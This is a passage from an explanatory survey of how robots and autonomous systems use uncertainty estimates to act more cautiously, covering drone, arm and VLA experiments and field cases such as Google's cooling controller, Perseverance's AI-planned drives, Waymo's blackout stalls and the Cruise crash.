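Kahn and colleagues train an ensemble of networks on resampled data. They also switch off random units on every pass, a technique called dropout, so that one network gives several answers. They used 50 networks in simulation but only five on the real vehicles, which had to choose actions in real time. They measure the spread in f, before the logistic function converts it to a probability, because the conversion would hide the spread. For example, f values of −10 and −4 are far apart, but they correspond to collision probabilities of 0.005 and 1.8 percent, which are both close to zero.

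At each step, the drone's planner compares 190 straight flights at different angles and speeds, carries out the first command of the one it scores best, and plans again. The candidates already include slower flights, so this method needs no separate rule for choosing one.

### Crashes during training

In simulation, the drone had to fly at 0.5 metres per second in a space with one cylindrical obstacle. With λ at zero, it ended up flying close to the target speed but crashed at high speed along the way. Higher values of λ led to fewer and slower crashes. With the highest values, the drone never reached the target speed.

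To test whether any penalty on speed would have this effect, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer and worsened performance on the task. A constant of 100 made training much safer but greatly worsened performance. Raising w without the uncertainty term did not make training safer. These comparisons suggest that the benefit depended on where the drone slowed down.

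The real drone, a Parrot Bebop 2, had to pass one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. It started with data from six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. During training, the pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the software recorded each takeover as a collision. Over five repetitions, the drone had substantially fewer collisions with λ at 2 than at zero, especially at high speed. With λ at 2, it also took longer to approach the target speed and was still below it at the end. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty estimates may have been too pessimistic, or that the planner may have kept using a poor strategy without trying others.

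The model car was free to hit things at full speed, with a target of 1.2 metres per second, and each experiment used about 15 minutes of driving. With the uncertainty term, the car had 13 percent fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, at a similar driving speed. This result comes from only two experiments per setting. If the car without the term had crashed 100 times above 0.6 metres per second, for example, a fall to 87 could easily be chance. The final planner avoided a collision in almost 70 percent of runs with or without the term.

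*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) ties a drone's speed more directly to ensemble disagreement. The software reduces the commanded speed as five predictions of the next latent state spread apart, and it can also brake the drone to a hover. In simulated forest flights with one of the trained policies, adding a separate shield that remembers obstacles the camera has seen reduced crashes from 72 to 22 percent of missions, but raised the share of missions that ran out of time from 3 to 23 percent. Because the shield produced these changes, they don't show what the slowing contributed.

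A robot may also need gentler control when it is uncertain about its current state. A drone that misjudges its position may correct hard for an error that doesn't exist. *Estimation-Aware Control on Quadrotor State Manifolds via Anisotropic Covariance Filtering* (Engelsman and Klein, 2026) describes a method that weakens the correction in whichever directions the position estimate is uncertain. The method doesn't measure uncertainty about what the drone's next action will do. With one type of controller flying at 10 metres per second, it reduced the tracking error by 24 percent.

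### Widening a range of safe settings

Safe Bayesian optimisation starts from a setting that engineers know to be safe and tries a new one only if a pessimistic estimate of its safety score is above a limit. SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, models the safety score with a Gaussian process, the same kind of model that Marco and colleagues used to weigh simulated trials against real ones.

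Suppose an arm has pulled a block at 10 millimetres per second and the tower's steadiness scored 6, where any score below 0 is unsafe. Before the trial, the model's estimate was 0 at every speed, with a standard deviation of 4. In the model, the scores at two speeds that differ by d millimetres per second have a correlation of r = exp(−d² / 450). After the trial, the estimate for a speed that differs by d from the tested one is 6r, with a standard deviation of 4√(1 − r²). The lower bound is the estimate minus two standard deviations.

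| Speed (mm/s) | Estimate after the trial at 10 | Lower bound | Estimate after a trial at 20 | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 3.6 | −2.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 2.5 | −4.8 | 2.7 | −1.0 |

After the pull at 10, the arm can go up to 20, where the lower bound is just above zero. It cannot try 25, even though the estimate there is well above the limit. If the pull at 20 scores 5, the permitted range extends to about 28, but if it scores only 1, the range ends at about 21.

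The guarantee holds only if the score changes gradually with the setting and the engineer knows roughly how gradually. In this example, the correlation formula expresses that knowledge. If the engineer had assumed that scores stay similar over twice the distance, the arm could have gone straight from 10 to 30. A harm that starts suddenly at a threshold, such as a block that jams above 18 millimetres per second, breaks the assumption of gradual change, because a pull at 10 gives no sign of it.

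In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause applied SafeOpt to a real quadrotor. They began with a safe controller that performed poorly, and report that the algorithm improved it quickly and safely without human intervention. That version used one score for both performance and safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to separate safety limits, tunes a quadrotor's controller for different flying speeds, and reports that the trials respected the limits with high probability. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) cites several successors, including a stagewise version and a Lipschitz version for cars. A Lipschitz condition is an explicit limit on how fast the score can change from one setting to the next.

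SafeOpt suits a robot that repeats one task and can adjust a few settings between attempts. It is less useful for a single unusual pull, because the tower changes after every turn and earlier scores may no longer apply.

### Fewer movements before the next look

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It usually produces a series of small movements, called a chunk, and the robot carries out some or all of them before it takes a new image. Carrying out fewer commits the robot to less movement between images without changing its speed or force.

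*Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's uncertainty to choose how many movements the robot makes before looking again. At each look, the model generates 20 chunks of future movements, and the software uses entropy to measure how much the chunks vary at each movement. It then averages the entropy over the first h movements and stops where that average rises most sharply, subject to a minimum amount of motion.

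If the first five movements have entropies of 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4, the running averages are 1, 1, 1, 1.75 and 2.2. The average rises most at the fourth movement, so the robot carries out the first three. It would also carry out three if the entropies were 4, 4, 4, 7 and 7. The rule depends on a rise within the chunk, so a scene that makes every movement equally uncertain would not shorten the chunk.

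They compared the rule with fixed lengths on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, with 100 attempts at each.

| Movements before a new image | Succeeded |
|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0% |
| 4 | 56.2% |
| 8 | 61.2% |
| 12 | 60.2% |
| 16 (the default) | 59.7% |
| Set by entropy | 62.0% |

The advantage over the best fixed length is within sampling error. On a real arm, the rule succeeded in 49 of 60 attempts, compared with 40 for the unmodified model (p ≈ 0.06). In one example, the unmodified model drove the gripper into the table, while the adaptive version stopped in time. Generating the extra chunks increased computing time per look from 83 to 106 milliseconds.

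The poor result for two movements shows that a smaller step can be worse. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of loss to jitter, since each new chunk can interrupt the plan behind the last one. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) also finds that performance peaks at one length and falls at shorter or longer ones.

### Doubt about what to do and doubt about what will happen

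Action entropy measures how undecided the policy is, not how surprising the outcome will be. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a task where this difference matters, in which a real arm had to pick a red cube from a stationary, slow or fast conveyor belt. With 45 attempts per version, the entropy rule never beat the best fixed length, and it failed on the stationary and fast belts.

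They explain that entropy is high when several movements would work equally well, and a new image doesn't help the policy choose between them. Entropy is low when the policy is confident, even if the cube is about to move out of reach. Under this rule, the robot therefore looked again at the wrong moments. Generating 20 chunks also doubled the wait for a new movement, from 0.14 to 0.29 seconds, during which the fast belt carried the cube another 7 millimetres.

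| Movements before a new image | Average time of successful attempts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15.1 s |
| 10 | 11.0 s |
| 15 | 8.6 s |
| Set by entropy | 7.4 s |

The best fixed chunk length in this experiment was 15. The shortest length took nearly twice as long to complete the task and succeeded less often. The policy barely moved the robot at the start of each chunk, so if the robot took a new observation too soon, the scene was almost the same and the policy repeated the same slow start. The entropy rule's short task time is hard to interpret because the average leaves out its failures.

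Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, try to remove the doubt that comes from having several good options. Their policy produces a chunk by refining random noise along a learned flow. At 90 percent of the way, the software checks whether nearby unfinished movements are converging on the same result. For a movement with D components, such as seven for an arm with a gripper, the score is

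U = ((1 − τ)² / τ) × [D + (1 − τ) × divergence]

where τ is 0.9. The divergence is negative where the flow draws neighbouring movements together. With D = 7, the score is 0.078 if the divergence is 0, and it falls to 0 if the divergence is −70. The score describes only the chunk the robot is about to carry out. When a robot can put either of two pots on the stove next, the entropy across 20 chunks rises sharply because some chunks go for each pot, but this score changes little.

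They tested it only in simulation. On tasks with objects moved from their usual positions, the results were close.

| Rule | Succeeded | Looks per attempt | Computing time per look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 movements | 47.2% | 22 | 68 ms |
| Entropy across 20 chunks | 48.7% | 31 | 583 ms |
| Flow score from one chunk | 49.2% | 28 | 204 ms |

Multiplying the last two columns gives about 1.5, 18 and 6 seconds of computation per attempt. If the robot had to stand still while computing, the flow score would add over 4 seconds per attempt for a gain of 2 percentage points. On a set of kitchen tasks, 52.3 percent of attempts succeeded with the flow score and 51.8 percent with a fixed length of 25. The entropy rule had a success rate of 47.1 percent, lower than both fixed lengths in the test.

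A score based on ensemble disagreement might be a better trigger. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports an evaluation by Römer and colleagues in which disagreement between policies correlated more strongly with task success than six other scores did, including entropy-based ones. That result supports using the score as a warning, but it doesn't establish that a new image would help when disagreement is high, and the conveyor test shows that it may not.

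### When moving slowly causes the failure

Moving more slowly can prevent some failures. In *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (2025), a drone completed 10 of 15 flights through a real forest at a target speed of 1 metre per second. At a target of 2 metres per second, every flight failed within 20 metres because the planned route kept changing and the controller could not keep up. The slower flights took an average of 89 seconds to cover 60 metres.

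The danger is often confined to part of a task. *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) ran a shirt-folding robot at two and three times its normal speed, and people had to intervene far more often, but mostly at one stage. Slowing the robot only at that stage would keep most of the time saved. A person worked a throttle during real runs, and the recorded choices were used to teach the system where to slow down. *SAIL* (2025) slows an arm when the path is complex or the gripper is about to open or close, and *TempoVLA* (2026) has the language model GPT-4o choose the speed from camera images, with instructions to go fast by default. These methods slow the robot for delicate movements, which may be familiar, and wouldn't necessarily slow it for an unfamiliar one.

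Slowing down can also make a situation unfamiliar to the policy. *FreeSpeed* (2026) notes that dividing each movement into smaller ones gives the policy images that are closer together than those in its training data, so it may no longer succeed. A controller that slowed down because of a high surprise score could therefore raise that score further.

Delay adds risk when objects are moving. On the fast belt, Li and colleagues increased the arm's speed from 20 to 30 movements per second, and the best method then succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts, up from 2. The arm finished each chunk of movements sooner, so the cube moved less before the next image.

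### Gentler contact

An arm can also reduce harm by yielding when it meets something. Its stiffness is the force it exerts for each unit of distance from its target position. If a board stops the gripper 2 centimetres short of its target, an arm with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre presses with 10 newtons, and one with a stiffness of 100 presses with 2.

*Diffusion-Based Impedance Learning for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks* (2025) describes an established rule for setting a robot arm's stiffness from human demonstrations. The arm is stiff in directions where the demonstrators' movements varied little and softer where they varied more. This variation resembles an uncertainty score, but it describes only past demonstrations, so it stays the same if someone moves the board.

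In *Compliance for Free* (2026), a policy learned to adjust a robot arm's stiffness while wiping ink off a board. Peak force was 8.6 newtons lower than with a fixed stiffness, and the arm made one protective stop, compared with six in 24 attempts at the fixed setting. The policy completed half its attempts, compared with about a third at the fixed setting. With so few attempts, the differences in stops and completions could be due to chance. In *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (2026), a vision-language model updates the stiffness about once a second, based on the scene and the measured force. Neither system uses a surprise score, so the results support yielding as a response but don't show whether predicted surprise is a good trigger for it.

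### What a small trial adds, and what it prevents

The methods differ in what they scale and in what the robot can learn from the smaller action.

| Method | What it scales | What a small trial provides |
|---|---|---|
| Collision cost | Speed | A recorded collision or safe run for retraining the networks |
| SafeOpt | A controller setting | A score that widens the permitted range or limits it |
| Shorter chunks | Movements per look | A new image, with no change to the policy |
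| Variable stiffness | Force on contact | A force reading that the controller can use at once |

A robot may learn little about fast movement from a slow trial. The drone in the experiments by Kahn and colleagues looked 1.5 seconds ahead. At 0.5 metres per second it covers 0.75 metres in that time, so its collisions provide examples of obstacles seen from close up. At 1.6 metres per second it has to recognise an obstacle 2.4 metres away. A drone that always flew slowly would lack examples from that distance and could stay uncertain about fast flight, much as in the turn-off phenomenon. SafeOpt avoids this problem by testing the edge of the permitted range.

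The simulated drone's slower collisions and the lower contact force in the wiping task are evidence of less harm per failure. The real drone had fewer collisions overall, as well as fewer fast ones. The car's result counts only fast crashes, so it could reflect fewer crashes or just slower ones. The tests of chunk length can show whether the robot failed less often, but not whether its failures were milder, because they measure only task completion and count a dropped banana the same as a gripper driven into the table.

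If damage grows with the square of speed, an assumption behind some speed limits in robot safety standards, halving the speed reduces total damage unless crashes become at least four times as common. Shortening a chunk gives the policy a new image sooner but leaves the speed of each movement unchanged, so it reduces damage only if the image arrives before the collision and leads the policy to change course.

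## Evidence from systems in use

The robots described so far worked on tasks that researchers had set up and could repeat. Machines in daily use meet conditions that nobody chose, and their operators have to decide in advance when the machine should be cautious and what it should do then. The best-documented cases are a data-centre cooling system, a Mars rover and two fleets of driverless taxis.

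| Case | What triggered caution | Response | What happened | Surprise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google cooling, 2018 | Low confidence in an action | Discard it and check the rest against limits | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling | A confidence estimate for every action |
| Perseverance, December 2025 | Any drive planned by the AI model | Check the commands on a digital twin | Two completed drives | None reported |
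| Waymo, December 2025 | Doubt at dark traffic lights | Wait for a remote worker to confirm | A backlog of requests and stalled cars | None reported |
| Cruise, October 2023 | A collision | Stop, then pull over | The car dragged a pedestrian 6 metres | None reported |

### Google's cooling controller

From 2016, neural networks at Google recommended settings for data-centre cooling equipment, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018 the company let the software control the equipment directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how it works. Every five minutes the controller takes readings from thousands of sensors, and the networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The controller picks the actions with the lowest predicted energy use that meet a list of safety constraints.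 A local control system at the data centre checks those actions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

The controller also estimates its confidence that each possible action is good, and discards low-confidence actions. Of the four cases, this is the closest to an explicit surprise score computed before acting, although it rates whether an action is good rather than whether its result is predictable. Gamble and Gao call the method uncertainty estimation but don't explain the calculation.

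The controller switches to a neutral state if it violates a constraint, and staff can take over at any time. Control then returns to the fixed rules that the automation industry already uses. Few robots have such a well-tested backup for an unfamiliar action.

Over nine months, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent, while the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Google kept the controller within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. Gamble and Gao said that Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

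The savings lost to this caution are hard to calculate. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40 percent for the earlier system, in which people approved the recommendations, and a later account in Data Centre Magazine (2026) repeats the figure. The difference of 10 percentage points between the two systems could reflect the narrower range, but also different sites or baselines. Nobody carried out the discarded actions, so the savings also don't show how many of them would have worked.

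One experienced data-centre operator told Gamble and Gao that he was amazed when the software used winter conditions to produce colder water than normal. The controller's confidence in that action was high enough for it to go ahead. A person's surprise and a model's uncertainty can therefore be high for different actions.

### Perseverance's drives on Mars

According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover, so nobody on Earth can intervene when a drive starts to go wrong. Human planners normally draw the route in advance as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and send it to the rover. For two drives in December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had Anthropic's Claude models plan the route instead. The models used orbital images and slope data to identify features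 such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a path between them, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

Before transmission, engineers ran the commands through a digital twin of the rover and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables to ensure that the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. A compatible command can still send a rover into sand that looks firm from orbit but gives the wheels too little grip.

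The check was standard procedure for the AI-planned drives, much as the PR2 simulated every drive that its engineer had marked. This makes sense on Mars even without a surprise score, because the terrain will stay much the same while engineers run the check, and no technician can free a stuck rover.

Perseverance also chose its own path between waypoints, using a height map made from its own data. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that planners study a reconstruction of the drive to understand why the rover chose one path over another. The second drive took two and a half hours, at an average of about 100 metres an hour. The slow pace, the rover's own data about the ground and the digital twin may all have contributed to the drives' success, and two drives can't separate their effects. Two drives are also weak evidence of reliability, because a method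 that failed three times in four would still succeed twice in a row about 6 percent of the time.

### Waymo's backlog during the power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo adopted these requests "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

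Waymo (2026) gives the sequence of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars began sending far more requests for confirmation than usual. Remote workers took longer to answer, and because a car waits for an answer, some cars stayed at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

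Such a backlog can grow quickly. As an invented example, suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they can answer 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, almost every car gets a prompt answer, but if 50 arrive, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request will take seven and a half minutes to reach the front.

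Waiting becomes less worthwhile as the queue grows. In the earlier example of an arm waiting for a technician, a reliable answer was worth the wait only if the delay lost less than 8 points. By the same threshold, if each minute blocking an intersection loses 1 point, a car should wait two minutes for an answer but not ten. Waymo's rule apparently set no limit on how long to wait. Testing a rule on one car at a time would miss this problem, because an outage makes many cars uncertain at once and they all depend on the same remote workers.

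Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so remote workers might have to free certain cars first. Doing so is difficult if every car is treated as independent. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stall was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition, which is at least 120 seconds in which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 needed someone to retrieve the car. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every stop had happened during a different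 crossing, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no such stop.

A small share of failures still caused serious disruption. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the head of the city's emergency management department told a city hearing in March 2026 that her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and had once waited 53 minutes on hold. Responders had to move stalled cars themselves. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, records that Waymo apologised and agreed that it relied too much on first responders to move its cars.

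Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Marking a region gives the cars information that reduces their uncertainty, so they can send fewer requests without using a looser threshold. But if someone draws the region wrongly, every car inside it will have the same wrong information.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

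| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but it doesn't consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane, and immediate braking would still avoid her |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
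| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a restricted driving mode |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

The pull-over was a backup action meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop away from traffic. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this condition doesn't necessarily have the lowest possible risk. In this case, it would have been safer for the taxi to stay where it had first stopped.

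Three errors led the software to move the taxi. It first lost the position of the pedestrian, who was close to the bumper, where the taxi's body hid much of her from its laser sensors. It then classified the crash as a side impact, which Fortune (2024) also reports as the error that preceded the pull-over. The third error involved the taxi's location. In the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state regulator, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the taxi was already in the outermost lane and so met the location requirement for stopping. But the lane's edge was mislabelled in the map, so the software treated the requirement as unmet.

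A surprise score might not have prevented this. Pulling over after a side impact is routine, so a score computed from the software's own description of the scene could well have been low. But a pedestrian the software had tracked for more than half a minute had vanished beside a collision, and one of the side cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. A useful check on the pull-over would have had to use this evidence against the description directly.

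Measuring surprise after the action did limit the harm. The taxi's software detected that the turning of its wheels didn't match its movement, and it stopped the taxi without recognising that someone was underneath. Otherwise the taxi might have continued for up to 30 metres. Like Cao and Bansal's filter, the software could react only once something had gone wrong, and five seconds passed between the wheel spin and the final stop.

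Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed permission from the remote assistance team before moving again. The team connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi had already begun to pull over. Waiting for the team would have blocked a lane briefly, a small harm compared with the possible injury. At Waymo's dark intersections, the likely harm from proceeding was much lower and the wait was much longer, so a rule of always asking or never asking would be wrong in one of the two cases.

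### Surprise measured on recorded driving

The first warning signs in the Cruise crash came from the movements of other people. In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), Waymo researchers Azadeh Dinparastdjadid, Isaac Supeene and Johan Engström studied how to measure how surprising such movements are. They combined definitions of surprise from cognitive science and neuroscience with a learned model that predicts how road users will behave, and applied them to recordings of real traffic. The surprise score rises when a driver or pedestrian does something to which the model assigned a low probability. They suggest using these scores to find near-collisions in recordings, model how quickly people respond, and evaluate human and automated driving.

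These scores measure surprise after the event, but they could help to test a forecast. An engineer could forecast the surprise of each recorded manoeuvre using only data from before it began, then check whether the manoeuvres with high forecasts also had high scores. However, the recordings would contain few manoeuvres that the car had rejected, and the forecast matters most for those.

### Missing comparisons and selective publication

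None of the four cases has a comparison group. Waymo's stalled cars were easy to count, but nobody can count the crashes that its requests for confirmation prevented. If, for example, 2,000 crossings involved a request and one in 500 would otherwise have ended in a crash, the requests prevented four crashes. At one in 100,000, they almost certainly prevented none. The published number of stops would be the same either way. At the March hearing, Waymo cited an 88 percent reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco, compared with human drivers. That comparison covers the whole service, so it can't isolate the effect of asking for confirmation.

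Operators also control much of the evidence. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a regulatory conference on 9 January at which Waymo withheld the number of stalled cars, which it had claimed was confidential. Three weeks later Waymo disclosed the data voluntarily, but still claimed confidentiality for similar data in other reports. Its filing mentions two cars that first responders had moved by hand, whereas the city's emergency manager spoke of many.

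Cruise's early accounts of its crash left out the dragging. Before its communications staff knew about the pull-over, they drafted a statement that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the pull-over, but the company kept giving the media and the public incomplete information. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, criticised the company's leadership but found no evidence that it had deliberately misled regulators. Much of the taxi's collision-response logic is blacked out in the public version of Exponent's analysis, so outside engineers can't test whether a different rule would have kept the taxi still.

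Google and JPL wrote the main accounts of their own successes, which biases those accounts toward success. News coverage tends to be biased toward failure, because reporters are more likely to cover several robotaxis blocking a junction than a cooling controller discarding a doubtful action. These biases don't cancel out, so the two kinds of source can't be combined to estimate how often caution helps.

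### Simulation and exit states in factories

Most industrial robots encounter fewer surprises than a taxi does because they repeat a single task, such as spray-painting cars. Rachman and colleagues put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million. Humanoid robots are still rare, but shipments may rise from about 2,500 in 2024 to 82,000 in 2026, and their makers want to use them for more varied work.

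Manufacturers often try out such changes in simulation. In an interview with Exame (2026), published on 24 September, Daniel Scuzzarello of Siemens, which sells digital twins of factories, said there is no reliable way to guarantee that a simulation will cover every situation on a real factory floor. He said the aim is to find more failures virtually and reduce uncertainty before the equipment goes into service. Engineers then test real equipment under controlled conditions and use the unexpected results to improve the twin. Siemens followed this order with the HMND 01 Alpha humanoid robot, which engineers developed in simulation before trying it on internal logistics tasks at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany.

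Scuzzarello also cited PepsiCo, which simulates machines, conveyor belts and workers' movements before changing its plants. By his account, the company identified up to 90 percent of potential problems before physical work began. The figure comes from the supplier, and calculating it requires counting the problems the simulation missed, some of which may not have appeared yet. It also concerns plant design, not the outcome of a single robot movement.

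*Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2 November 2026) argues that engineers should define and approve an exit state for when someone withdraws a factory robot's permission to act partway through a movement, because stopping midway can create risks of its own. Existing rules may already cover part of the problem. PackML and ISA-88, standards used in packaging and batch production, define states such as holding and stopping, and many valves return to a set position if power fails. Gill-Lakhowal recommends checking how much these rules cover instead of assuming that they are complete.

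He separates withdrawn permission from faults and hazards because a safe action can still be unauthorised. A high surprise score could be one reason to withdraw permission, and the robot would then need the same kind of exit. He proposes withdrawing permission at random points during an action and comparing the machine's behaviour with the approved plan. Engineers should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors. With a delay of 200 milliseconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels another 20 centimetres before it begins to respond.

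Interrupting a normal action at random times tests the exit at many stages, but won't necessarily test it under abnormal conditions. Cruise's engineers could have interrupted thousands of ordinary trips and seen the taxi pull over correctly each time. To find the flaw, they would have had to include a person under the car and a wrong map in the same test.

### Speed and force limits near people

Scuzzarello recommends speed limits, collision prevention, emergency stops and human supervision even for robots that have trained extensively in simulation. Similarly, international standards for industrial robots, chiefly the ISO 10218 series, allow people and robots to share a space under conditions that don't depend on how accurate the robot's model of the task is.

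One method, speed and separation monitoring, keeps the robot far enough away that it can stop before a person reaches it. The minimum distance is roughly

distance = person's movement until the robot stops + robot's movement before it brakes + braking distance + margin for error

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake, and it travels 0.15 metres while braking. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the required distance between them is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20, or 1.09 metres. If the arm moves at half the speed and brakes with the same force, the distance is 0.69 metres. It falls by less than half because the person keeps walking while the arm reacts and brakes.

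The other method, power and force limiting, permits contact but restricts its force and pressure. The limits differ between parts of the body, so a movement that is acceptable near a person's thigh may be too forceful near the face. Engineers have to consider both a brief knock, after which the person can move away, and contact that traps a hand against a table.

An NVIDIA system uses cameras around the worksite to detect people the robot's own sensors miss, and can change the robot's behaviour in response. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building parts of NVIDIA's safety platform into its system for detecting people.

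A surprise score can make a robot move more slowly than these limits require, but a low score doesn't allow it to exceed them, so the limits still apply when the score misses a danger. They work best against the harms they were designed to prevent. The Cruise taxi stayed well below the street's 40 km/h speed limit throughout, and it never exceeded 12 km/h while dragging the pedestrian.
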